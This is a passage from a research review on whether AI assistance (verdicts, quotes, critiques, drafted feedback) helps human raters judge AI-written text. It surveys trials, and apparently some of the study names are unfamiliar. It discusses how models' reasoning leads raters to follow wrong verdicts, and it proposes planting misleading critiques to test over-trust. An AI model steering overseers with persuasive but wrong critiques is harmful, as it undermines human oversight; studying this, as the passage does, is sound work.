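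When the assistant was wrong about a sentence, a bare verdict did not make raters' judgments significantly worse. A verdict with a confidence score did, and a verdict with reasoning made them worse still. Apparently people follow a wrong verdict more readily when it comes with support. Quotes may be safer because if the assistant finds the right page but misreads it, a rater who sees only the page can still reach the right conclusion. Search results without selected quotes made no clear difference, so part of the benefit of quotes probably comes from the assistant's choice of what to read.

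The two opposed reports neither helped when the assistant was right nor hurt when it was wrong. Raters may have ignored the reports, which had twice as much text as the next longest kind of help. The researchers also had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides. Still, the result agrees with Parrish and colleagues' experiments, in which opposed arguments by human writers did not help.

Verdicts might work better with a stronger assistant. Compared with quotes alone, reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by 6.7 points where the assistant was right and lowered it by about 18.5 where it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, raters would do better with verdicts wherever the assistant was right more than about 73% of the time (18.5 ÷ 25.2). But on sentences where Jain and colleagues' assistant had high confidence, it was more accurate alone than any group of raters, so verdicts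 may help raters most on the sentences that least need human ratings.

The researchers also offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they judged at least six sentences and got 80% of them right. With the bonus, unassisted raters did better on the sentences the assistant got wrong (67.1% accuracy, compared with 61.4% without it), so they evidently tried harder. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still followed the assistant's mistakes. Raters who saw quotes no longer did significantly better than unassisted raters on the same bonus (72.4% accuracy, compared with 68.9%).

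### Evidence in other experiments

Si and colleagues had already found that Wikipedia passages misled people less than a model's explanation did. The passages contained everything needed to check a claim in 81.5% of cases. In the other cases, people who read the passages were less accurate, and the accuracy of the model's explanations fell from 80.4% to 67.6%. Showing raters the evidence therefore protects them from a model's bad reasoning, but not from a search that misses what they need.

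*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found less harm from explanations. In its experiment, 208 people saw claims from fact-checking websites, along with a model's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents they could click to open. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation. People chose to use the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and explanations made no clear difference to either figure. But fewer people opened every document when they had an explanation (55% and 57% in the two groups, compared with 83% in the group without one).

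Everyone in this experiment saw a verdict, so it cannot show what happens when raters see none. The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true, but in trial sessions people focused on the documents and paid little attention to the model. The researchers instead asked people to choose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. The results suggest that explanations are less dangerous when the evidence is one click away. But evidence can mislead too. The researchers had hidden the names of the sources, and some people considered documents more credible just because they contained statistics.

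Another option, called evaluative AI, is to show evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared it with conventional explanations for people reporting illegal online content, who had to pick the legal provision that applied. When the AI was right, people decided faster with conventional explanations, but accuracy did not differ reliably (86.7% with conventional explanations and 82.0% with evaluative AI). When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell significantly less with evaluative AI.

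Evidence slowed DeepMind's raters down, but it can also save time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court cases with an assistant that supplied citations. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement they had to check. One possible reason is that the citations pointed into documents the reviewers already had to read, while quotes from the web gave DeepMind's raters more to read.

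### Letting the model decide when it is confident

Jain and colleagues also combined the verdicts of the model and the raters. They used the model's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, which was the case for 1,638 sentences. For the remaining 280, several people rated each sentence and the majority decided.

The table shows how the result depended on who rated those 280. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published totals.

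| Who rated the 280 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 60% | 87.7% |
| First-round raters without help | about 71% | 89.3% |
| Raters with quotes, some of them practised | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Practised raters without help | about 78% | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with quotes | about 79% | 90.5% |

Every combination beat the model alone, which was already more accurate than a majority of unassisted raters (84.7% in the first round), so the results show complementarity in the strict sense. The gain from 87.7% to 91.3% amounts to about 69 more correct verdicts.

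It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the quotes. The 89.3% came from raters new to the task, while the group that reached 91.3% was open to anyone from the earlier experiments, so the two-point difference combines the effects of quotes and practice. Practised raters without help later reached 90.3%, even though fewer of them rated each sentence (about 3.6 on average, compared with up to 5.5). The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which tends to make a method look better than it would on new sentences. A similar cutoff worked best with later raters, but they judged the same sentences.

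Even perfect raters could have raised the system's accuracy only to about 93.5%. The model made about 236 mistakes, and about 124 of them were on sentences it was confident about, which no person would check. Better help for raters cannot fix those mistakes, so further improvement would have to come from a better model or a better way of choosing what people see.

Other researchers have found it hard to make this choice well. Even when Shi and colleagues picked the best of their rules for each dataset and confidence measure after seeing the results, the combined verdicts averaged 0.3 points below those of the model or the people, whichever did better alone. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the model alone. On their deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Splitting the work by confidence depends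 on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, as the fact-checking assistant often was.

Shi and colleagues found that people's mistakes correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' mistakes did with each other (0.60). A second model would therefore not be an equal substitute for the people, who could correct more of the first model's errors if the system can find the right cases to send them.

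### When raters get better

Jain and colleagues later ran a third round with raters from the same pool, an average of 471 people per experiment. Individual unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, they got 74.1% right, about the same as less practised raters who had quotes to help them.

Quotes no longer made a significant difference. The full report, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Even the majority verdict of raters who saw the full report was right on only about 68% of the 280 sentences, as calculated from the published totals. Among raters without help, the majority did better than the average individual. This contrast would be expected if the report led several raters to make the same mistake.

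Practice improved individuals much more than groups. The accuracy of majority verdicts on the full set rose from 84.7% to 85.8%, while individual accuracy rose by more than seven points. The later majorities had fewer votes, so this comparison understates the groups' improvement. Practice may also have mainly reduced the occasional mistakes that voting already corrects. Like help, practice may therefore matter more to a company that buys one rating per text than to one that pools several.

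The raters may not all have learned, either. Weaker raters may have dropped out while better ones stayed, and some had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) offers similarly tentative evidence. Agreement rose as people labeled attempts at social influence, which may mean they became more competent, especially those who were already experts.

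Many of DeepMind's practised raters had used the assistant in earlier rounds, and experiments on other tasks have had conflicting results on whether AI help improves people's later work without it. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who trained on cancer diagnosis with an AI's help later judged 71.0% of cases correctly without it, compared with 67.8% for those who had trained alone. But in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to an AI did worse at arithmetic and reading comprehension, and gave up more often, than people who had never used one. DeepMind's third round was open to raters from all the earlier groups, so it can't show whether raters learned anything from the assistant.

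A company that tests an assistant once on new raters cannot assume the result will last. It would have to keep a comparison group that works without the assistant and repeat the test as the raters gain experience. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason.

### Asking for the rater's opinion first

Raters might also rely more on their own judgement if they had to answer before seeing any help. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with pictures of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI offered suggestions, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

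When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the three other designs combined. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with those designs, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. The designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer deciding first over a forced wait.

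Experts who give their own answer first still move towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates and then saw an AI's. They gave the two about equal weight in their final estimates, and relied on the AI more under time pressure. Equal weight would be sensible if the AI were about as accurate as the pathologist, but it is too much when the AI is wrong.

Even if recording raters' opinions before showing them the help only partly prevents over-reliance, it shows exactly what the help changed. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a study of long material in which twelve experts scored teaching videos alone, then again after seeing an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately falsified. A company could do the same with long answers and critiques, but raters would have to judge each answer twice.

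### From fact-checks to critiques

A critique shows the rater where to look and offers a judgement, as the one about Birkin's silver bus did. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that most of the benefit comes from showing raters where to look, and most of the risk from the judgement, although none of their raters saw a critique. Software could show a phrase from the summary beside the relevant lines of the source, ask the rater what is wrong, if anything, and only then reveal the critique. When Saunders and colleagues added quotes to their critiques, raters worked faster but found no more flaws. Those raters still saw the critic's judgement, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of quotes alone.

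Showing evidence without revealing a verdict is harder for a critic than for a fact-checker. DeepMind's assistant produced quotes for both accurate and inaccurate sentences, so the presence of quotes did not reveal its verdict. A critic that points only to suspected flaws reveals its verdict by what it points to. To avoid this, it would also have to point to sentences it considers correct, which would give raters more to check. Some flaws, such as the silver bus, also can't be shown with a quote, so a rater has to search the text or trust the critic.

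Checking single sentences also leaves much of a long answer untested. Suppose an answer has 20 factual sentences and a system has a 91.3% chance of judging each one correctly. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all 20 right only about 16% of the time (0.913²⁰), compared with about 7% for the model alone at 87.7%. Even 20 correct verdicts would not show that the answer is good. An answer about why lakes turn green could describe algae accurately in every sentence and never mention that some blooms are poisonous. It could also spend most of its length on a minor cause or put the main one where few readers would notice it. No rater in this study had to look for such flaws, and an assistant that checks one sentence at a time has no step for finding them.

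## What has been found for essays, papers and other long texts?

In trials on essays, papers and proposals, help from a model led people to write more feedback and give more similar scores. There is little evidence that written critiques make people's judgments more accurate, partly because accuracy is much harder to define for a long text.

A longer text has more places for errors. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) examines an economics course in which markers check each essay against about 35 separate points. One expert needed more than 13 hours to do this for 60 essays. Markers also disagree about what a point requires. For "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution", one teaching assistant expected a full explanation of why a policy would work, while another accepted the name of a policy.

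*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) lists ten criteria for judging research papers, taken from 13 sets of reviewing guidelines. It classifies only one of them, complete reporting, as something reviewers can check fairly reliably from the paper itself. For five others, including technical soundness, it says reviewers have only part of the evidence. For the remaining four, which are novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue, it says there is no reliable ground truth when reviewers have to decide. No fixed rule turns these criteria into a score, so two reviewers can find the same flaws and reach opposite verdicts. Checking a long answer sentence by sentence avoids this problem only because it leaves out the overall judgement.

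### Feedback on student essays

Lu and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the University of Michigan in early 2025, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants (TAs). Students wrote two essays that applied economic ideas to real events. For each, they submitted a draft, received feedback from a TA and submitted a revision. The researchers randomly assigned TAs and their classes to work with or without AI suggestions on the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second.

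The suggestions came from FeedbackWriter, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each point in the marking guide, it highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the student has met the point and drafts a comment. A comment on an unmet point is similar to a critique, but it is usually phrased as a question to avoid giving away the answer. For example, when a student had discussed only how a water tax affects consumers, the system suggested asking who bears the burden of the tax. Comment boxes start empty, and TAs choose whether to insert a suggestion. TAs in the other group had the same marking guide and a similar screen, and both groups could use stock comments from earlier terms.

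With FeedbackWriter, teaching assistants (TAs) gave 6,121 comments on 703 drafts. About 51% of the comments began as AI suggestions and 22% as stock comments. TAs edited 806 (about 18%) of the comments they adopted. They reversed 11.3% of the model's judgements about whether a student had met a point.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per first draft, essay 1 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
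| Comments per first draft, essay 2 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Words of feedback per draft | 157 | 286 |
| Problems named per draft | 3.61 | 4.07 |
| Comments with accurate content | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Average gain from first draft to revision | 17 points | 23 points |

The feedback was 82% longer but named only about 13% more problems, an increase the researchers did not consider significant. Some of the extra text summarised what the student had already done or suggested what to do next. The share of accurate comments did not fall, so the TAs were evidently not passing on many false ones. Another model, GPT-4.1, classified the comments and judged their accuracy, but its labels agreed closely with the researchers' on a sample.

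Students who received the AI-assisted feedback improved their essays more. Their first drafts were slightly weaker, and after adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated the advantage at five percentage points, or about two more items met in the marking guide.

GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. If it misread a point in the marking guide, a TA could pass that misreading on to a student, and GPT-4o would then give the student's revision credit for following it. Lu and colleagues argue that this bias should be small because students wrote the essays themselves and the suggestions did not give the answers. They also had an expert check 60 essays, and the model agreed with 84.6% of the expert's judgements. This supports the scores overall but does not show that the scoring was equally fair to both groups. The two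 groups did about equally well on a later test, which people graded without knowing which feedback each student had received.

### Useful feedback and accurate grades

Better revisions show that the feedback was useful, but not that the TAs graded accurately. A TA could ask a helpful question about a draft and still give it far too high a grade. A mistaken objection can also be useful if it prompts the student to explain something more clearly, but it makes the grade less accurate if the TA deducts marks for it.

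TAs who used FeedbackWriter gave scores that varied less from one TA to another. They may have understood the marking guide better, as several said in interviews, or they may have been following the same model. All of them said they used the model's judgements when assigning scores, although they also said they formed their own opinions first. Lu and colleagues compared the expert's judgements with the model's but not with the TAs', so the trial cannot show which group of TAs graded more accurately.

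A rough calculation suggests that the TAs missed some of the model's mistakes. The expert disagreed with 15.4% of the model's judgements, while the TAs reversed 11.3%. If the model was wrong as often on the essays the TAs marked as on those the expert checked, and every reversal was correct, the TAs left more than a quarter of its mistakes uncorrected. The researchers cite the TAs' acceptance of 88.7% of the judgements as evidence that the model scores essays well. But the TAs could see those judgements while marking, so their agreement may partly reflect reliance on the model.

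The TAs thought it was safer for the model to be too strict than too lenient. They could easily dismiss an unfair objection, but might not recheck a point the model had marked as met. This is a reason to be careful with any critic that also marks parts of a text as fine.

The suggestions did not reduce grading time, although one TA said that the work was "much quicker with the AI". *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) also found no time saving in a trial with 11 TAs on homework in a machine-learning course. The researchers randomly chose which answers came with an AI draft of feedback. When TAs had a draft, they gave optional feedback 10.8 percentage points more often and spent about 10.5 seconds longer per answer on it. Students found the comments about equally useful with or without AI help. The drafts appeared only after the TA had graded the answer,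 so the experiment did not test how critiques affect grades. A company could use the same order to collect critiques without letting them influence a rater's score.

### Four reviewers and one shared critique

Wang and colleagues propose that whoever writes a critique of a paper should not also decide how much that critique counts. To see whether this could work, they had ChatGPT 5.1 write a detailed critique, without a score, of a paper that ICLR, a large AI conference, had rejected in 2025. Four newly recruited reviewers, all researchers or doctoral students in AI or AI security, read the critique and rated the paper.

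| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 | 5.75 | 2.1 |
| Reviewers who shared one AI critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 | 0.5 |

On ICLR's scale, 3 means reject, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it, and 8 means accept. The original reviewers therefore disagreed about whether the paper was good, while almost all the new ones called it borderline. Two of the new reviewers never opened the paper, so their ratings of 5 and 6 came entirely from the critique.

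The critique may have brought the ratings closer together by helping reviewers see the paper more clearly. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may instead have anchored reviewers, pulling their judgements towards a shared starting point. The critique listed many strengths and many weaknesses, which could make almost any paper seem borderline.

Averaging several ratings reduces the mistakes that reviewers make independently, but leaves any mistake that they all take from the same critique:

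typical error of the average = √(shared error² + individual error² ÷ number of reviewers)

If four reviewers work alone and each is typically wrong by 2 points, independently of the others, the average of their ratings is typically wrong by 1 point. If a shared critique cuts their individual errors to 0.5 points but misleads them all by 1.5 points in the same direction, they agree much more closely, but their average is wrong by about 1.5 points. With these individual errors, which roughly match the spreads in the table, the critique would improve the average only if the shared error were less than about one point. The shared error in this case is unknown because nobody knows what rating the paper deserved.

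One paper is too few to settle the matter, and Wang and colleagues chose this one partly because its reviewers had disagreed so much. Such wide disagreement is unusual, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without a critique. The study did not test this with a group of new reviewers who had no critique. The original ratings also date from after the authors had replied to their reviewers, whereas the new reviewers saw no reply.

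All four new reviewers found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who had opened the paper, thought the quality had suffered and worried that the critique might be biased.

The study also shows that a critique only loosely determines a score. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from the critique it had written, it gave an 8, although the people who read that critique gave 5s and a 6. It also inferred a 6 from the comments of the original reviewer who had given the paper a 3.

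### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

A much larger trial tested how written reasons affect verdicts on whole submissions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, recruited 228 people to screen 48 real proposals for improving access to health care. The proposals came from a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to see no recommendation, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with the model's reasons.

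Screeners who had the model's help were nine percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. When the model objected on factual grounds, seeing its reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed it. But when it objected on a matter of opinion, which is harder to check, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they could read its reasons. This was true of both experts and non-experts.

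Reports of the trial disagree about whether this influence improved decisions. The abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups with AI help outperformed unaided screeners over 3,002 decisions, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later account in which only the bare recommendation improved decisions, and reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have let through. In both accounts, screeners who saw reasons followed the AI more often but were no more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation. The DeepMind raters who checked single sentences also followed a wrong verdict more readily when it came with reasoning.

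The panel could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. The reasons also came with an explicit pass or fail verdict, so the trial did not test the effect of critiques alone.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a larger randomised trial in peer review, in which a model commented on over 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. The comments were meant to make the reviews more informative, and the model did not give reviewers a critique of the paper.

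### Better critics

The critic's quality may no longer limit this kind of help. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 scholarly papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts well to give authors constructive advice before they submit to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

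Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with web search and instructions written for an AI. GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews without knowing which was which, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims roughly one-third as often as the human reviews.

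Slightly older models did clearly worse. When Kim and colleagues asked scientists to compare whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on only 48.6% of papers.

In Saunders and colleagues' early test, only human-written critiques clearly improved raters' choices between summaries. An AI critic that now outperforms paid experts might improve those choices too. But King and Worthington did not test whether reading the AI reviews helps people judge papers, or whether following them helps authors write better ones. The service had also told its reviewers to focus on helping authors revise, not on whether a paper was good enough to publish.

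Better critics may also give raters too much to read. Biswas and colleagues found that the AI reviews at the AAAI conference were longer than readers wanted and overemphasized minor issues.

None of these trials gave raters critiques of a complete AI-written answer, such as medical advice or a research report, and then checked the raters' verdicts against known errors. Planted flaws would make such a test possible. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) made 1,164 altered versions of 257 AI conference papers, with one contradiction inserted into each version. They mapped how the claims in each paper support one another to measure how far each contradiction was from a main claim. AI reviewers caught fewer of the contradictions farther from a main claim, which suggests they were better at finding the more serious errors.

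Researchers could give the same papers to people with and without an AI review, and count how many contradictions each group found and how many papers each group wrongly trusted. However, the planted errors might be easier to find than real mistakes, because human raters who checked 50 of them thought that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

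## How much can rest on few raters and short tasks?

The trials show fairly clearly that a model's help changes what raters report and decide. They are weaker evidence of how much that help would improve routine rating, because most had few raters, short tasks or both. The table compares four of the main trials.

| Trial | Raters | Texts | Minutes per text | Help | Ground truth | Raters assigned at random? |
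|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | OpenAI contractors, number not reported | Summaries, number not reported | About 6 | Up to eight critiques | Planted flaws, in misleading summaries only | Not reported |
| Krishna and colleagues | 4, the best of 23 candidates | 96 news summaries | At most 3 | Highlighted errors, suggested edits and evidence | Planted errors | Not reported; each rater worked with and without help |
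| Jain and colleagues, main comparison | Ten groups averaging 72 crowdworkers | 611 sentences, 280 of them in the main analysis | About 4 | Parts of a fact-checking report | Majority of three trained raters | Not reported |
| Shi and colleagues | 416 crowdworkers | 3,957 items | Varied by task | Candidate answers or split tasks | Existing labels and answer keys | Not established |

None of the four teams reports assigning raters to conditions at random. Two trials on longer texts did assign raters randomly, the one on student essays with 11 teaching assistants and the one on health care proposals with 228 screeners.

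The gaps in the first row matter because OpenAI's trial is the main one that used critiques. Saunders and colleagues thank 19 contractors by name, but they introduce the list with "including" and thank them for training data in general, so the number who took part in the trial could be smaller or larger. The appendix on the contractors gives no total. The researchers generally gave 5% of tasks to ten contractors each to check how well they agreed, so the pool had at least ten people.

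The published standard errors allow a rough estimate of the number of summaries. For a yes-or-no result, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of cases. Unassisted raters found 27% of planted flaws, with a standard error of 5 points, which implies about 79 summaries. Assisted raters found 45%, which implies about 99 summaries at the same standard error. So the check on planted flaws probably covered 80 to 100 misleading summaries, or more if several came from the same passage.

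### Why 600 judgements can be worth 154

One rater's judgements tend to resemble each other. A strict rater finds fault with most texts and a lenient one with few, so a tenth judgement from the same person adds less information than a first judgement from someone new. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of judgements per rater, and *ρ* (rho) is how alike one rater's judgements are. *ρ* is 0 if a rater's judgements resemble each other no more than they resemble other raters' judgements, and 1 if each rater gives the same judgement every time. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would carry the same information.

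If 20 raters make 30 judgements each and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. Their 600 judgements are then worth about 154. A standard error that ignores this is too small by a factor of √3.9, or almost 2. Spreading the same 600 judgements over more people recovers much of the loss:

| Raters | Judgements each | Design effect | Worth in independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 3.9 | 154 |
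| 60 | 10 | 1.9 | 316 |
| 200 | 3 | 1.2 | 500 |
| 600 | 1 | 1.0 | 600 |

Asking the same 20 people for more judgements helps much less. With a *ρ* of 0.1, their judgements can't provide more information than 200 independent ones (20 ÷ 0.1), however many they make.

A *ρ* of about 0.1 seems realistic for this kind of work. In Jain and colleagues' study, the standard error for the gain from quotes is about what 520 independent ratings per group would give. Each group produced up to about 1,190 ratings of the 280 difficult sentences, or 16 to 17 per person. That suggests a design effect of about 2.3 and a *ρ* of about 0.08. The calculation is rough, partly because the researchers discarded some ratings from the people who had rated the most.

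The full design effect applies when each rater works in only one condition, as in that study. If the unassisted group happens to include several careless people, the help looks better than it is. The problem is milder when each rater works both with and without help, because a careless person is careless in both conditions and the comparison largely cancels this out. The remaining problem is that some people benefit from help more than others. In the example, two separate groups of 20 raters would each make 600 judgements. If the same 40 people instead made half their judgements with help and half without, the standard error of the comparison would fall by more than half, assuming help affected everyone equally.

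*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) collected 14,700 ratings from three experienced raters, who scored 14 model-written summaries of each of 50 products on seven qualities. With a *ρ* of 0.1, these ratings are equivalent to only about 30 independent ones for estimating how highly raters in general would score the summaries. They are much better evidence of which summaries are better than others, because all three people rated every summary.

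### Errors that leave out the raters

Saunders and colleagues calculated their standard errors either by resampling passages or with the ordinary formula for an average. Resampling passages shows how much a result might change with different texts, but not with different raters.

Correlation between judgements by the same contractor may not matter much for the planted flaws. If 19 contractors shared about 90 assisted judgements, each made fewer than five on average, and a *ρ* of 0.1 gives a design effect of just under 1.4. Even if nobody worked in both conditions, the gain would shrink from 2.5 standard errors to about 2.2. If ten contractors made all the judgements in each condition, the gain would be about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

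The raters are a bigger worry in Krishna and colleagues' trial. Its statistical test compares summaries checked with and without the tool, and the researchers don't mention accounting for differences between the four raters. All four worked in both conditions, so differences in their strictness and skill should largely cancel out. But results from four people are weak evidence of how the tool would affect anyone else. Even if the tool made no difference, all four raters' results would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

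The four also had to use the tool in their qualifying test, so the researchers may have selected people who were unusually good at using it.

A very large study can still have few raters. The 11 people who judged Shi and colleagues' robot tasks without help made about 1,920 judgements. If *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is about 18, so those judgements provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. Shi and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals for their main results by resampling questions, so the intervals don't reflect this loss of information.

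Jain and colleagues allowed for differences between raters in their main comparison, but in their analysis of the later round with practised raters they allowed for differences between conversations instead. Those raters judged only about four of the difficult sentences each, so the correction for differences between raters is small. With a *ρ* of 0.08, the harm from showing the full report falls from 2.9 standard errors to about 2.6, which is still significant.

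### A critic that learned from the people it helped

Another weakness of OpenAI's trial was that contractors from a single pool trained the critic, used its critiques and checked the reported flaws. Adding more raters from that pool would not have fixed this. If the contractors shared a blind spot, such as accepting summaries that give too much space to a minor point, the critic would seldom mention that flaw and the raters would seldom report it. The contractors who checked the reports would be unlikely to notice the omission.

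Shared habits could also inflate the count of flaws. If the contractors tended to complain about missing details, the critic would have learned to do the same, and both the raters and the judges would have found its complaints reasonable. This may partly explain why reports of missing content increased the most.

OpenAI's quality checks may have made the contractors more alike. Saunders and colleagues discussed tasks with them on Slack and occasionally checked their work by looking at how often others criticised it and how well the contractors' rankings agreed. Such checks are a sensible way to get consistent data, but people can agree and all be wrong. The planted flaws are the best safeguard against this because they were known in advance.

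Raters from outside the group might gain more from the critic because its standards would be new to them, or less if they disagreed with those standards. DeepMind's study avoided the problem by having one group write the fact-checks that trained the assistant, another supply the ground truth, and a third, crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, do the rating.

### Instructions and task length

OpenAI's raters had to list every flaw they could think of, so they had a reason to read all eight critiques and adopt any that seemed defensible. In routine scoring, a rater only has to choose a number. Critiques might have less effect there, because some raters would read only the first and others would ignore them all. But critiques might have more effect on a rater who would otherwise have skimmed the text and missed a serious error. Only a trial with ordinary scoring instructions could show which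 effect is larger.

Jain and colleagues required raters to pass a short quiz, asked them to put quality before quantity, and repeatedly warned them that the assistant could be misleading. The raters still followed wrong verdicts when these came with reasons. People who get no warnings might follow such verdicts even more often.

Tasks that take about six minutes also give raters little opportunity to benefit from help. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries were not very hard to judge, and that positive results on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones.

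Expert rating can take far longer. For *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten specialists spent more than 120 hours evaluating 200 summaries, or over half an hour on each. Each specialist judged an average of 20 summaries and explained the scores in writing. If critiques saved a quarter of the time spent on each summary, they would save more time than OpenAI's entire task took.

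A few hours of work also can't show how raters' trust in a critic grows. Suppose a critic gives seriously misleading advice on one text in 50. A rater who judges 36 texts, the average in DeepMind's main comparison, has a 48% chance of never seeing such advice (0.98³⁶). A full-time rater would see it eventually, but perhaps only after accepting hundreds of good critiques and losing the habit of checking them. DeepMind's raters had less reason to become so trusting, because the assistant was wrong about 40% of the difficult sentences.

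These raters could take part for only one to three hours, so the study also could not measure the tiredness that builds up over a working week. Its later round did show that the benefit of quotes disappeared as raters gained practice, but most of the other trials tested people only once.

### What a small trial can show

A small trial can still detect a large effect. Researchers need about 110 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 45%, which was the gain on planted flaws. They need about 1,300 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 32%. OpenAI's trial was therefore only slightly too small to have that chance of detecting a gain as large as the one it found.

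When a small trial finds a significant effect, it tends to overstate the effect's size. The standard error of the gain in OpenAI's trial was about 7 points, so only a gain of about 14 points or more would have been significant. If the true gain were 10 points, any significant gain the trial found would have been too high. The rise from 27% to 45% is good evidence that the critiques helped, but weaker evidence that they helped by as much as 18 points.

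A few trained raters can also be more useful than a large crowd. *Real-World Summarization* recruited 124 crowdworkers with approval rates above 90%, ran three pilot studies, and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks. Only 24% passed. One check was a summary that mentioned views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. The paper concluded that crowdworkers are not suited to evaluating long material that may require subjective judgement.

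OpenAI's contractors did this sort of work for hourly pay, so they probably resemble the people who rate text for AI companies more closely than a random crowd would. A company that only wants to know whether critiques help its own 20 raters can test those 20, with each person working both with and without critiques. It would have to test again when its staff changed.

### A trial that would settle the main doubts

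The most useful next trial would run for several weeks and test whether critiques make raters' routine verdicts on long AI-written answers more accurate. Researchers would recruit trained raters who had no part in training the critic and randomly assign them to work with or without critiques. The raters would spend about half an hour checking each answer, then decide whether it contains a serious error and give it an overall score.

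Half of the answers would contain a serious error. Some errors would be planted, and others would be errors that a model made unprompted and specialists found. After every fifth verdict, the software would prompt the rater to list the flaws they had noticed. The researchers could then measure recall and precision without turning every task into a search for flaws.

Raters would have to stay in one condition throughout, because the trial should show what happens as they get used to the critic. The full design effect therefore applies. Suppose unassisted raters reach the right verdict 70% of the time, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. That is slightly less than the six-point gain from quotes in DeepMind's main comparison. If each rater judges 40 answers and *ρ* is 0.1, the calculation is:

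- independent judgements per group: 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250
- design effect: 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9
- actual judgements per group: 1,250 × 4.9 ≈ 6,120
- raters per group: 6,120 ÷ 40 = 153

The 7.85 is the standard multiplier for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level. Recruiting 160 raters per group would leave room for a few to drop out. If all 320 judged ten answers a week for four weeks, they would work 6,400 hours. This is a lot, but Jain and colleagues recruited for 3,200 hours in their third round alone. Detecting a gain of ten points would take far fewer raters, about 36 per group.

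With 640 different answers, ten raters in each group could judge each one. The researchers would also need reliable ground truth, and having two specialists check every answer at the headache specialists' pace would add about 770 hours.

To test whether raters become too trusting, the researchers would give assisted raters misleading critiques for four answers in the first week and four in the last. A critique might, for instance, leave out the serious error and dwell on trivial points. Unassisted raters would judge the same answers. The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if accuracy on these answers fell at least ten or eleven points more among assisted raters than among unassisted raters between the first week and the last.

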